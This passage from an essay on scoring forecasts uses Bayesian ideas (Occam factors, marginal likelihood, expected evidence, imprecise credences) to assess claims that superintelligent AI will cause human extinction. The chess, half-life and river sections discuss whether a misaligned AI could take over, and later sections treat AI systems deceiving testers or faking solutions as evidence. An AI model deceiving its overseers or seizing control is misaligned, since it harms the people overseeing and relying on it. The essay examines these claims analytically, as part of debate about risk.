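Yudkowsky calls such theories "semitechnical". If one assigns 80% to its favoured answer on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions and is right on eighty of them, it scores about 28 bits better than someone who answers 50% every time, a likelihood ratio of more than 200 million to one. A risk model could gain a similar advantage without ever describing a particular AI system in detail. But its defenders would still need to produce a list of questions that they had answered in advance, even though Darwin's theory succeeded.

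### The Occam factor

The walnut theories have fixed probabilities, but many scientific theories contain parameters, quantities that can be adjusted to fit the data. A theory with enough parameters can fit any data. In 1608 Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and measured how far it flew afterwards. A simple quadratic law comes close to his seven measurements. A sixth-degree polynomial, which has seven parameters, fits them all exactly, but Jefferys and Berger show that its predictions for greater heights are implausible.

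Bayesians judge a flexible hypothesis by averaging over all its possible settings. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, give the example of a coin that lands heads four times in ten flips. If the coin is fair, this result has a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis allows the chance of heads to be 10%, 20% or any other multiple of ten up to 80%, all equally likely at the start. Its best setting, 40%, gives the result a higher probability, 0.25, but most of the other settings fit badly, and the average over all eight is only 0.11. The result therefore favours the fair coin by nearly 2 to 1.

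Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. It is the likelihood of the whole hypothesis, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. It can be split into two parts:

marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The flexible coin's average of 0.11 is its best fit of 0.25 times an Occam factor of about 0.45. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) explains that this factor always lies between 0 and 1. When every setting in some range is equally likely beforehand, the factor is roughly the width of the part that fits the data divided by the width of the whole range. If the flexible hypothesis also allowed 90% and 100%, its best fit would stay the same, but its average would fall to 0.09. A parameter that makes no difference to the predictions incurs no penalty, so the penalty is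 for spreading out predictions and not for complexity as such.

A theory with one unknown, constant setting loses most of this likelihood early on. Suppose the shopper believes that the price always ends in the same number, somewhere in the fifties, but doesn't know which. Her theory assigns about 9% to the first 51, just as the vague theory does. It then assigns 89% to a second 51, while the vague theory assigns 9% again. If the price varies, her theory fails as soon as the number changes.

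### From Jeffreys to MacKay

The idea began with Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who proposed around 1920 that scientists should give simpler laws a higher prior probability. Jeffreys admitted that he could not state this rule precisely enough to produce exact numbers. In his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*, he also developed tests in which a law with many adjustable parameters beats a simpler one only if it predicts considerably better. This preference for the simpler law does not depend on giving it a higher prior probability. Mattei therefore counts two versions of Occam's razor in Bayesian statistics, one in the prior probabilities of the theories and one in their marginal likelihoods.

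According to Jefferys and Berger, Jeffreys never explicitly described the effect of his tests as a form of Occam's razor, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes was apparently the first to do so, in 1979. David MacKay's 1991 thesis then made the method popular in machine learning. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, think that MacKay's 2003 textbook explains it most clearly. Suppose someone sees what looks like one block behind a tree. It could be two blocks side by side, with the trunk hiding the gap. But if blocks come in ten equally common heights, two separate blocks will have the same height only one time in ten.

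Jefferys and Berger applied the method to a real dispute. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts slowly around its orbit, and by the late nineteenth century astronomers could not explain about 43 arc-seconds of this drift per century (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree). They proposed an undiscovered planet, rings of matter, a slightly flattened Sun and small changes to Newton's law of gravity. Each proposal had a quantity they could adjust to match the data. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, implied a drift of about 42.9 arc-seconds and had no such quantity to adjust.

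In 1921 Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity, reported a measured value of 41.6, with a standard error of about 2. Einstein's theory gives that value a probability density of 0.16 per arc-second. An adjustable Newtonian theory gives it 0.20 if someone sets the theory to exactly 41.6, but before the measurement the theory also allowed many other values, positive and negative. Jefferys and Berger represented this range of values as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because a much larger anomaly would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. This reduces the Newtonian theory's density at 41.6 to 0.0056, so Poor's figure favours Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1.

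The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. The ratio never fell below 27.8 to 1. Even when they allowed any curve that is symmetrical around zero and falls off on both sides, the ratio stayed above 15 to 1.

Other comparisons are much more sensitive to such choices. Mattei analysed data on ozone levels in New York, using wind speed, temperature and sunshine as possible predictors. As he widened the range of effects he treated as plausible beforehand, all three predictors dropped out of the preferred model one after another, although the data had not changed. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which very wide priors favour the simplest model regardless of the data.

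A flexible theory can escape the penalty if its holder reinterprets it after seeing the data. If someone sees four heads in ten flips and then decides that his hypothesis meant 40% all along, his Occam factor becomes 1. Anyone who says that an AI risk model has lost a particular number of bits should therefore show what its holders committed themselves to and check, as Jefferys and Berger did, whether other reasonable readings of the holders' words would change the result.

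### Whether ordinary people penalise flexible theories

If people already reason this way, they may not need a formal rule to protect them from theories that allow too many outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues tested whether people do in two online experiments. In the first, 178 participants imagined being scientists on another planet who were studying two equally common species of frog-like animal, velmos and zorgits. A quarter of velmos have two red spots. Some participants read that all zorgits have two spots, others that they have between one and four, and others that they have between one and 100, with every number in the range equally common. In both species, the young inherit their mother's number of spots.

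The participants then learned that their assistants had found a mother and two babies with two spots each. They chose which species the family belonged to and rated how strongly they preferred that choice, which gave a scale from 1 (strongly velmos) to 6 (strongly zorgits). By Bayes' rule, the odds favour zorgits by 4 to 1 in the first version, are even in the second and favour velmos by 25 to 1 in the third. The average ratings fell in the same order, from 4.62 to 3.95 to 2.55.

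That arithmetic is easy, so the researchers designed a second experiment with hard arithmetic and 180 new participants. At Halloween, Mrs Miller fills a pumpkin with 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 bags of Skittles. Mr Miller fills another. In one version he uses exactly 100 bags of each. In the other two, a computer picks a random number of bags for each kind of sweet, either from 91 to 100 or from 1 to 100. Some children take 99 bags of each from one of the pumpkins. If the computer picked 99 twice, Mr Miller's pumpkin explains this perfectly. But when it could pick any number from 1 to 100, picking 99 twice is so unlikely that the odds favour Mrs Miller by 104 to 1. The average ratings again moved towards her as his range widened, from 4.34 to 3.39 to 2.51.

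Participants gave similar answers when asked which hypothesis was more likely and when asked which was the better explanation, though the second experiment showed a small difference that the researchers could not explain. Few participants could say how they were choosing. Only 6% in the first experiment and 11% in the second mentioned anything related to flexibility when they justified their choices.

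The results support the claim that people penalise flexibility, but they do not show that people penalise it by the right amount. Odds of 25 to 1 and 104 to 1 produced almost the same average rating. The researchers also excluded 68 people from the first experiment and 91 from the second for failing a comprehension check. Most importantly, they told participants the full range of possibilities and the probability of each. They note that people may have to rely on cruder guides when rival theories describe very different mechanisms, as theories about the motives of AI systems usually do. Martin's theory does not specify a range of possibilities, and these experiments do not show whether people would recognise that as a flaw.

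### When the better record belongs to the worse forecaster

Lotfi and colleagues object to a common use of marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the data were under a model before it learned anything from them. People often want to know how well the model will predict new data after that learning, which marginal likelihood may not show.

The earlier forecaster who learned about a bent coin from its flips shows how. Suppose she competes with a rival who gives heads 85% every time. After a hundred flips with ninety heads, the rival is about 2 bits ahead, because she did badly at the start. But she now gives heads 89%, which is closer to the truth, so she is the better person to ask about the next flip. If the coin keeps landing heads nine times in ten, her total will not overtake the rival's until about the 290th flip.

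Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies, then compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The nine-frequency model came much closer to the true curve, but the three-frequency model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 against 28.9. The nine-frequency model predicted better after about 50 points, yet its marginal likelihood stayed lower until nearly 300. The cause was a prior that gave too much probability to strong high-frequency waves. When the researchers corrected it, the nine-frequency model predicted well from the start.

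They also compared 25 designs for image-recognition networks. With wide priors, those with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be worse at classifying new images. Nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood of such large networks exactly, and the approximation they used penalises the number of parameters too heavily, so the result is evidence against the approximation as well as against marginal likelihood. As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional version of marginal likelihood that scores only a model's later predictions.

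They do not object to using marginal likelihood to compare fixed hypotheses, and they cite the Mercury case with approval. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis about superintelligence is closer to that case, if they attach likelihoods to it. A forecaster who, after each new release, revises her estimate of how often AI systems cheat is more like the learner with the bent coin. Her early mistakes count against her initial beliefs, but they are a poor guide to how accurate her next forecast will be.

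Defenders of marginal likelihood point out that it does measure prediction. Mattei describes a theorem by Fong and Holmes (2020), which shows that the log marginal likelihood equals a model's average score for predicting held-out parts of the data from the rest, taken over held-out parts of every size. But that average includes cases where the model has to predict the whole data set without having seen any of it, which Lotfi and colleagues want to leave out. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies to them, arguing that a high marginal likelihood also brings a mathematical guarantee of good performance on new data. However, a model with a better guarantee can still perform worse, and the primer describes the debate as "far from concluded".

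Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the conditional version can also fail, because it still averages over part of the learning process and may miss how good the model has become by the end. He says the various measures agree given enough data, but even a large amount may not be enough, and they can then rank models in opposite orders. The record of how advanced AI systems behave is short, and developers keep changing the systems, so the risk model with the best total score so far may not give the best forecast of how the next system will behave.

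## The view that the outcome can be predicted when the path cannot

When people ask for near-term predictions, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can foresee what AI will do next year, but that where it leads is much easier to foresee. Their book opens by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls", in a passage that Lincoln Quirk quotes in his review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers a stranger will choose for her lottery ticket or which numbers will come up, but she will almost certainly not win. An ice cube left in hot water for ten minutes will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will end up. They write that in much of physics "we know where almost all paths lead".

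They count human extinction by superhuman AI as an easy call, but when and how it would happen as hard ones. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The book includes a story of an AI takeover, but *Resources for Part II* explains that it is not a prediction. A story built on twenty plausible choices, each with a 70% chance of being right, has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right as a whole. They believe that most of the other possible stories also end in human extinction.

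Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, holds a milder version of this view. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that the early commercial uses of advanced AI are in some ways harder to predict than its longer-run consequences.

Easy calls can fail. When flight attendant Vesna Vulović's airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972, anyone would have expected her to die, but she survived. A forecaster who had given her death a 99.9% probability would have scored about −10 bits. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her survival as a reason for hope.

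### What the chess case supports

The main illustration of this view is Stockfish 17, a program that plays chess far better than any person. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* points out that someone who could predict the program's moves would have to play at least as well as it does, yet anyone can predict that it will win. Suppose an amateur thinks four moves are equally likely at each of the program's forty turns. She has 80 bits of uncertainty about its moves and almost none about the result. One amateur used players' ratings to estimate his chance of beating an earlier version, Stockfish 14, at 1 in 1.3 million.

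Yudkowsky used a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asked whether his belief in the skill of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance", since he could not predict Kasparov's moves. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for either man in any given position. But he expects Kasparov to win, and he would be wrong if Kasparov lost or drew.

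Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People considering a sufficiently intelligent program become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result. That seems odd, because in chess the moves determine the result. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains it by imagining an amateur who plays against Stockfish and against an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to her. She might give the same probabilities to either opponent's next move, but she expects to lose only to Stockfish. If Stockfish makes a move that looks bad, she concludes that she has missed something, whereas such a move from the random player is probably just bad. As one reader commented under *Belief in Intelligence*, probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result, because one also has to know that he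 is trying to win.

The belief that Stockfish will win has real content because it rules out a loss and implies that some moves along the way are very unlikely. One of the book's easy calls, set in 1975, is that future chess programs will not throw away their queens.

Barnett doubted that the chess analogy applies to AI. In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, he asked why anyone should treat humanity as a single player in a game that one side must lose. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just having more resources. These questions don't arise in chess, because the rules define winning, programmers built Stockfish to win, and its rating rests on a huge number of finished games. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned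 AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The chess analogy mainly addresses the second. If a catastrophe requires three steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, its probability is only about 73%.

Even the chance of success depends on where each side starts. An amateur can beat Stockfish if Stockfish has only a king and three pawns. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* adds that the real world is so uncertain that greater intelligence might help only on average over a very long time. A brilliant meteorologist can hardly forecast the weather a year ahead better than anyone else. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that each extra step of foresight requires exponentially more computation. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could plan a takeover in detail a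 year in advance, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could succeed by adjusting its plans as it goes, as a sailor does to reach port without a year's weather forecast.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on whether future AI will resemble a chess player. Ngo argued that the theory of agents that choose actions for their expected results is precise in artificial settings but may be only a metaphor elsewhere, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows". He wanted impressive advance predictions as evidence that the theory was more than a metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the standard for an empirical theory, such as Newton's theory of gravity, to something more like calculus. He thought the proper question was how anyone knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction. The distinction is fair, but that question still needs an answer,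 and researchers can look for one in the AI systems that exist before superintelligence.

### An atom with a one-minute half-life

One person who replied to Barnett suggested a simpler case, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

The atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying in the first minute, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A forecaster who knows this and predicts the minute of decay loses 1 bit half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time and 3 bits an eighth of the time, for an average of exactly 2 bits over all possible minutes. The chance that the atom lasts an hour, or sixty half-lives, is about one in 10^18, so the entropy of whether it decays within the hour is about 5 × 10^−17 bits.

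The half-life model does not predict exactly when the atom will decay, but it can still fail badly. If the atom has not decayed after an hour, the model scores −60 bits. A rival model with a half-life of one hour scores −1, so this single observation favours the rival by 59 bits. After three hours without decay, the scores would be −180 and −3.

The model also makes sharp predictions about large numbers of atoms. Of a thousand atoms, about 500 should remain after one minute, with a 95% chance that the number is between roughly 470 and 530. About 250 should remain after two minutes, and about one after ten.

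A physicist might be sure that each atom will decay within the hour but think every minute equally likely. She and the half-life model agree almost perfectly about the endpoint, so checking after an hour cannot show which is right. But she expects about 983 of the thousand atoms to remain after the first minute, far more than the model predicts. Watching even one atom would help, because if it is still there after ten minutes, that favours her view by about 850 to 1.

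Confidence in the endpoint can also depend on what happens along the way. An atom with a one-minute half-life that has lasted 59 minutes has only a 50% chance of decaying before the hour is up. Physicists trust the half-life model because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences, so confidence about where AI leads has to come from theory or from observing less capable systems.

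### Asteroids, climate and equilibrium

Barnett objected that forecasts usually get worse the further ahead people try to predict. One person answered that scientists can make a reasonable forecast of the climate in 2100, although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett thought the proper comparison was between the climates of 2040 and 2100, because climate is an average and weather is a single value.

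One participant then gave an example where the later date is easier to predict. Suppose the Gulf Stream will probably collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that it is still flowing in 2040, and a 95% chance that it has stopped by 2100. The question about 2040 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the question about 2100 has only 0.29. Distant outcomes can therefore be more predictable than nearer ones, but showing this requires an argument specific to the case.

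Another participant proposed a more useful rule, that someone who knows what will happen later can usually predict some, though not all, of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth knows where it will appear on the way, though she may not know its colour. A climate model for 2100 implies something about 2040 and 2070, even if it can't predict tomorrow's weather. People who predicted that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had an estimate for two months, whether or not they knew how hard it would be to make a vaccine.

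People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would be able to fly because birds can, and he didn't need to know what an aircraft would look like. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because it would violate the conservation of energy. But Leonardo's reasoning supports only the claim that flight is possible. Barnett accepts the parallel claim that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he rejects an 80% chance of extinction. The patent examiner relies on a law that engineers and physicists have tested on many ordinary machines.

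Chemistry comes closer to the example Yudkowsky and Soares need. Chemists can often predict the stable end of a reaction more easily than its intermediate stages. Barnett replied that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a stable end. He had seen no compelling argument that AI will lead to one particular end state largely regardless of how people develop it. Even if there were such an argument, showing that everyone dies in that end state would take further evidence. For example, AI systems might hold most of the world's resources while people live comfortably on the rest.

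### What a confident forecast of the outcome owes

The probability of an outcome is an average over all the paths that could lead to it, so confidence about the outcome limits how probable some paths can be. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. She also accepts that a reliable way of reading an AI system's goals, if researchers found one in time, would cut that chance to 20%. The discovery would make a safe outcome 80% likely, but she gives safe outcomes only a 5% chance overall, so she can give the discovery at most about a 6% chance. If she thinks several alternative discoveries would help as much, she can still give at most about a 6% chance that researchers make any of them in time.

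She must therefore predict that researchers will very probably not make such a discovery before superintelligence arrives. She can avoid this prediction by holding that nothing observable beforehand would lower the risk. But then no observation, including misbehaviour by current systems, can raise her estimate either.

She should also make predictions about any mechanism that she claims is already at work. According to the book, training gives AI systems preferences that their developers did not intend. A model based on this claim should predict how often tests will reveal such preferences, and whether they become more or less common as systems grow more capable. An optimist may give similar probabilities, and then the results will not favor either view.

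Someone who holds this view does not have to give a date, a design for the dangerous system, a method of takeover or a list of the products that companies will sell first, unless her confidence depends on one of these. If she expects catastrophe because progress will be too fast for anyone to react, she has to give probabilities for its speed. Yudkowsky has made a similar distinction. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, he treated it as certain that a capable enough AI can climb to superintelligence, but said that his model did not firmly constrain how fast AI might improve before then.

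A forecaster can be very unsure of the speed and still make a forecast that can be scored. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts the gap between AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four and 75% that it lasts less than ten. That makes four equally likely ranges and 2 bits of entropy, the same as for the minute in which the atom decays. A rival who gave 80% to a gap of less than a year, and divided the other 20% equally among the three longer ranges, would score 1.7 bits better than Alexander if the gap lasted less than a year and 1.9 bits worse if it lasted longer.

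### How present and future credences must fit together

A person's confidence about an outcome also has to agree with what she expects to believe later. Under the conservation of expected evidence, her credence today is the average of her possible future credences. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out what this means for people watching AI improve.

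He first points out that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her surer. A 1% chance of a very large fall in her confidence balances the likely small rise.

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 80% of 50% plus 20% of 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith worries that people in this position say 10% or 20% because a future system does not feel real to them, and then jump to 50% when they meet it. He had made a similar mistake in 2021, when he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Those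 figures implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems arrived, and he realised he expected to be much more frightened than that.

The same rule limits how often large changes of mind should happen. If a person's credence is 5%, she should assign at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 50%. Anything higher would pull the average of her future credences above 5%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk of catastrophe at one in five million. Thorstad should have assigned no more than a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise his estimate above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe should assign at most a 10% chance to ever dropping to 50%.

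Some people should nevertheless expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. She expects to pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. If it jumped to 50%, the missing sign could not justify the change.

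The arrival of powerful AI can work like the missing sign. Suppose a pessimist gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and catastrophe a 95% chance if it does. Leaving other dangers aside, her overall estimate is 76%, and it should rise towards 95% as superintelligence gets closer. Rapid progress justifies that rise, but it isn't evidence for the 95% itself, which is the part optimists dispute.

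To change the 95%, she would need evidence about how AI systems behave, and she would have to accept it whether it raised or lowered her estimate. Carlsmith once heard someone who worried about AI say that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Suppose a pessimist at 90% thinks there is a 30% chance that the next systems will behave well even when they believe nobody is watching, and says that this result would lower her estimate to 80%. Any other result should raise it to about 94%. If she expects any other result to raise it to 99%, her estimate today should be 93%.

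A forecast can move repeatedly in one direction without the forecaster having made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the community on Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Each change could have been a response to a real surprise. But a forecaster who expected in 2022 to move the date earlier again should have done so then.

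Carlsmith warns against applying these rules too strictly to people. A person who is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, and a second later say one in 10^40. She has seen no evidence that could justify a change by a factor of ten billion, but she never had a worked-out set of future credences. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled soon after 2021, which by his rule should have had less than a 50% chance. He says he may have seen enough new evidence to justify the change, or his first number may have been wrong. If it was wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and use the better number.

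## The view that deep uncertainty does not fit in a single probability distribution

Carlsmith would replace a badly chosen number with a better one. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person who can move from one in 10^50 to one in 10^40 without new evidence should not have given a single number. They hold that evidence sometimes supports only a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all fit what the person knows.

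The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, where someone can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. People now often call this kind of uncertainty Knightian or deep uncertainty.

### Why a flat distribution can claim too much

Miriam Schoenfield compares two coins in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017). You know that the first is fair. All you know about the second, the mystery coin, is that its chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Everyone agrees that the fair coin's probability of heads is 50%. Many people would also say 50% for the mystery coin, because they have no reason to favour either side, but the philosopher James Joyce thinks this is a mistake. He says that if you answer 50%, you are acting as if you had grounds to rule out a biased coin, and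 that you should instead hold a set of probability distributions with at least one for every chance between 5% and 95%.

A Bayesian can answer that she rules nothing out. She treats every bias in the range as equally likely, and the average happens to be 50%. But this flat distribution also gives two heads in a row a probability of 32%, compared with 25% for the fair coin. Her evidence allows anything from 0.25% to 90%, so her only basis for 32% is her decision to weight the biases equally.

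That decision also depends on how she describes the problem. Suppose all anyone knows is that some ability of AI systems takes between one and four years to double. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, the chance that the ability doubles in under two years is one third. If she treats every speed as equally likely, from a quarter of a doubling per year to one per year, the chance is two thirds, even though both distributions are flat and cover the same range.

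Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give an example in which the evidence sets the range. You see someone put three red balls into an urn, then seven balls whose colours you can't see. The chance of drawing red is between 30% and 100%. The statistician Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of such ranges, interpreted them as prices. You might pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is red, and refuse to sell it for less than a dollar. At prices in between, you would neither buy nor sell. Joyce treats the width of the range as a rough measure of how unspecific the evidence is.

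### Hypotheses with no likelihood

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a problem more serious than a wide range of probabilities when he wrote about intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent being designed living things. The probability that such a being would give vertebrates the eyes they have depends on what it wanted and was able to make. The hypothesis alone specifies neither, so Sober concluded that it has no likelihood.

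Philosophers call the missing pieces auxiliary assumptions, and nearly every hypothesis needs some. Einstein's prediction for Mercury, for example, required the mass of the Sun, but astronomers could estimate that mass without assuming his theory. Sober asked for the same kind of independent support for assumptions about the designer. Someone who infers the designer's aims from the eye and then uses those aims to explain the eye has not tested the design hypothesis.

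A hypothesis with no likelihood is different from one with a low likelihood, such as the fair-coin model given a particular sequence of twenty flips. Without a likelihood, a hypothesis cannot be compared with a rival on the evidence, so it is wrong to say that the evidence has counted against it.

The claim that AI systems are deceptive at heart does not imply any particular probability of a faked solution without assumptions about what the system wants, whether it knows that it is being tested and what it could gain by faking. The claim that AI systems are harmless at heart also needs assumptions, about how often a harmless system would fake a solution out of confusion or because its training rewarded finished work. Across every possible set of assumptions, the resulting probabilities of a faked solution would range from 0 to 1.

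### Vacuous sets and sets that learn

A credal set is vacuous when it contains every distribution. The probability of any event that is neither certain nor impossible then ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. Someone with this credal set would pay nothing for the ticket on the red ball and would not sell it for less than a dollar.

Evidence does not narrow the predictions of such a set under the usual way of updating a credal set, which applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution. Suppose a bent coin lands heads ninety times in a hundred flips. One distribution in the set puts all its weight on a 1% chance of heads. It gave the observed flips a tiny but nonzero probability, and because it gives no weight to any other bias, Bayes' rule leaves it at 1% for the next flip. Another distribution does the same with 99.99%, and others are more extreme. The range for the next flip therefore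 still runs from 0 to 1, and a million more flips would not narrow it. The holder could discard distributions that predicted badly, but she would need a rule for which ones to discard, and with that rule she would no longer be free of commitments.

In 1996 Walley proposed a set that starts with the same range for the next trial but does learn, the imprecise Dirichlet model. For trials that either succeed or fail, each distribution in the set behaves as if someone had already seen a small number of imaginary trials, called *s*. The distributions disagree only about what share of those imaginary trials succeeded. After *n* successes in *N* real trials, the probability of another success lies between these limits:

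lower limit = n / (N + s)

upper limit = (n + s) / (N + s)

With *s* = 2, the range before any trials is 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10 trials, it is 7/12 to 9/12. The lower limit comes from counting both imaginary trials as failures, and the upper limit from counting both as successes. The real trials soon outnumber the imaginary ones, so the range narrows.

| Forecast of the next trial | Before any trials | After 7 successes in 10 | After 70 successes in 100 |
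|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flat distribution over every possible chance of success | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0–100% | 58–75% | 69–71% |
| Vacuous set | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

A person who starts with a range from 0 to 1 may therefore be deeply uncertain, if she has committed to a way of narrowing the range, or may have nothing to say, if she hasn't. The choice of *s* is a matter of judgment, and *s* = 1 would give a range of 64% to 73% after the ten trials.

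The model also assumes that the trials are alike. If seven of ten AI systems faked a solution, the range of 58% to 75% applies to an eleventh system of the same kind. When a developer changes how it trains its systems, an observer has good reason to widen the range again, but the formula provides no way to calculate by how much.

### Extinction probabilities and public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument of this kind about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to accidents among a reference class of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics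 well enough to extrapolate. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable events and no reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgment.

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%.

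Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record could show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the log score to reveal the better one reliably. But that number falls to about 100,000 if both forecast the same events, because luck then affects them almost equally, and to roughly a thousand if all the events also have true probabilities below 1%. The log score can therefore detect exaggerated fears of rare events, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction.

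Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the way forecasts are scored is one reason published estimates may be too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. A Bayesian would disagree that this is a distortion and say that 0.5% is simply what she believes. Someone who prefers credal sets would report both figures without averaging them.

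Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and they leave companies free to use extinction forecasts in their own decisions. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and a number without a method behind it does not do that. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

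In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. Their approach resembles decision-making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods that researchers at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere developed for problems such as water planning. Analysts test policies against many possible futures, without first assigning probabilities to them, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them.

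The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the more sweeping criticism that no later observation could correct a 30% estimate of extinction from AI. If AI turns out well, the forecaster can point to the other 70%. By contrast, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, anyone could check his figure against the next year's records.

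That is true of any single forecast, including Ruth's 25%. The essay is more persuasive when it points out that researchers have no tested model connecting what they can measure, such as how often AI systems deceive their testers, to the chance of extinction. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists had models that predicted deaths from hospital data, and they could check the predictions.

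A credal set can represent this gap. Suppose testers catch an AI system deceiving them. That may mean that deception is common, or that testers have become good at catching it. A person who started with a 10% chance of catastrophe might be able to say only that the likelihood ratio lies between 1/2 and 4. Her estimate then ranges from 5% to 31%, which is wider than it was before she received the evidence.

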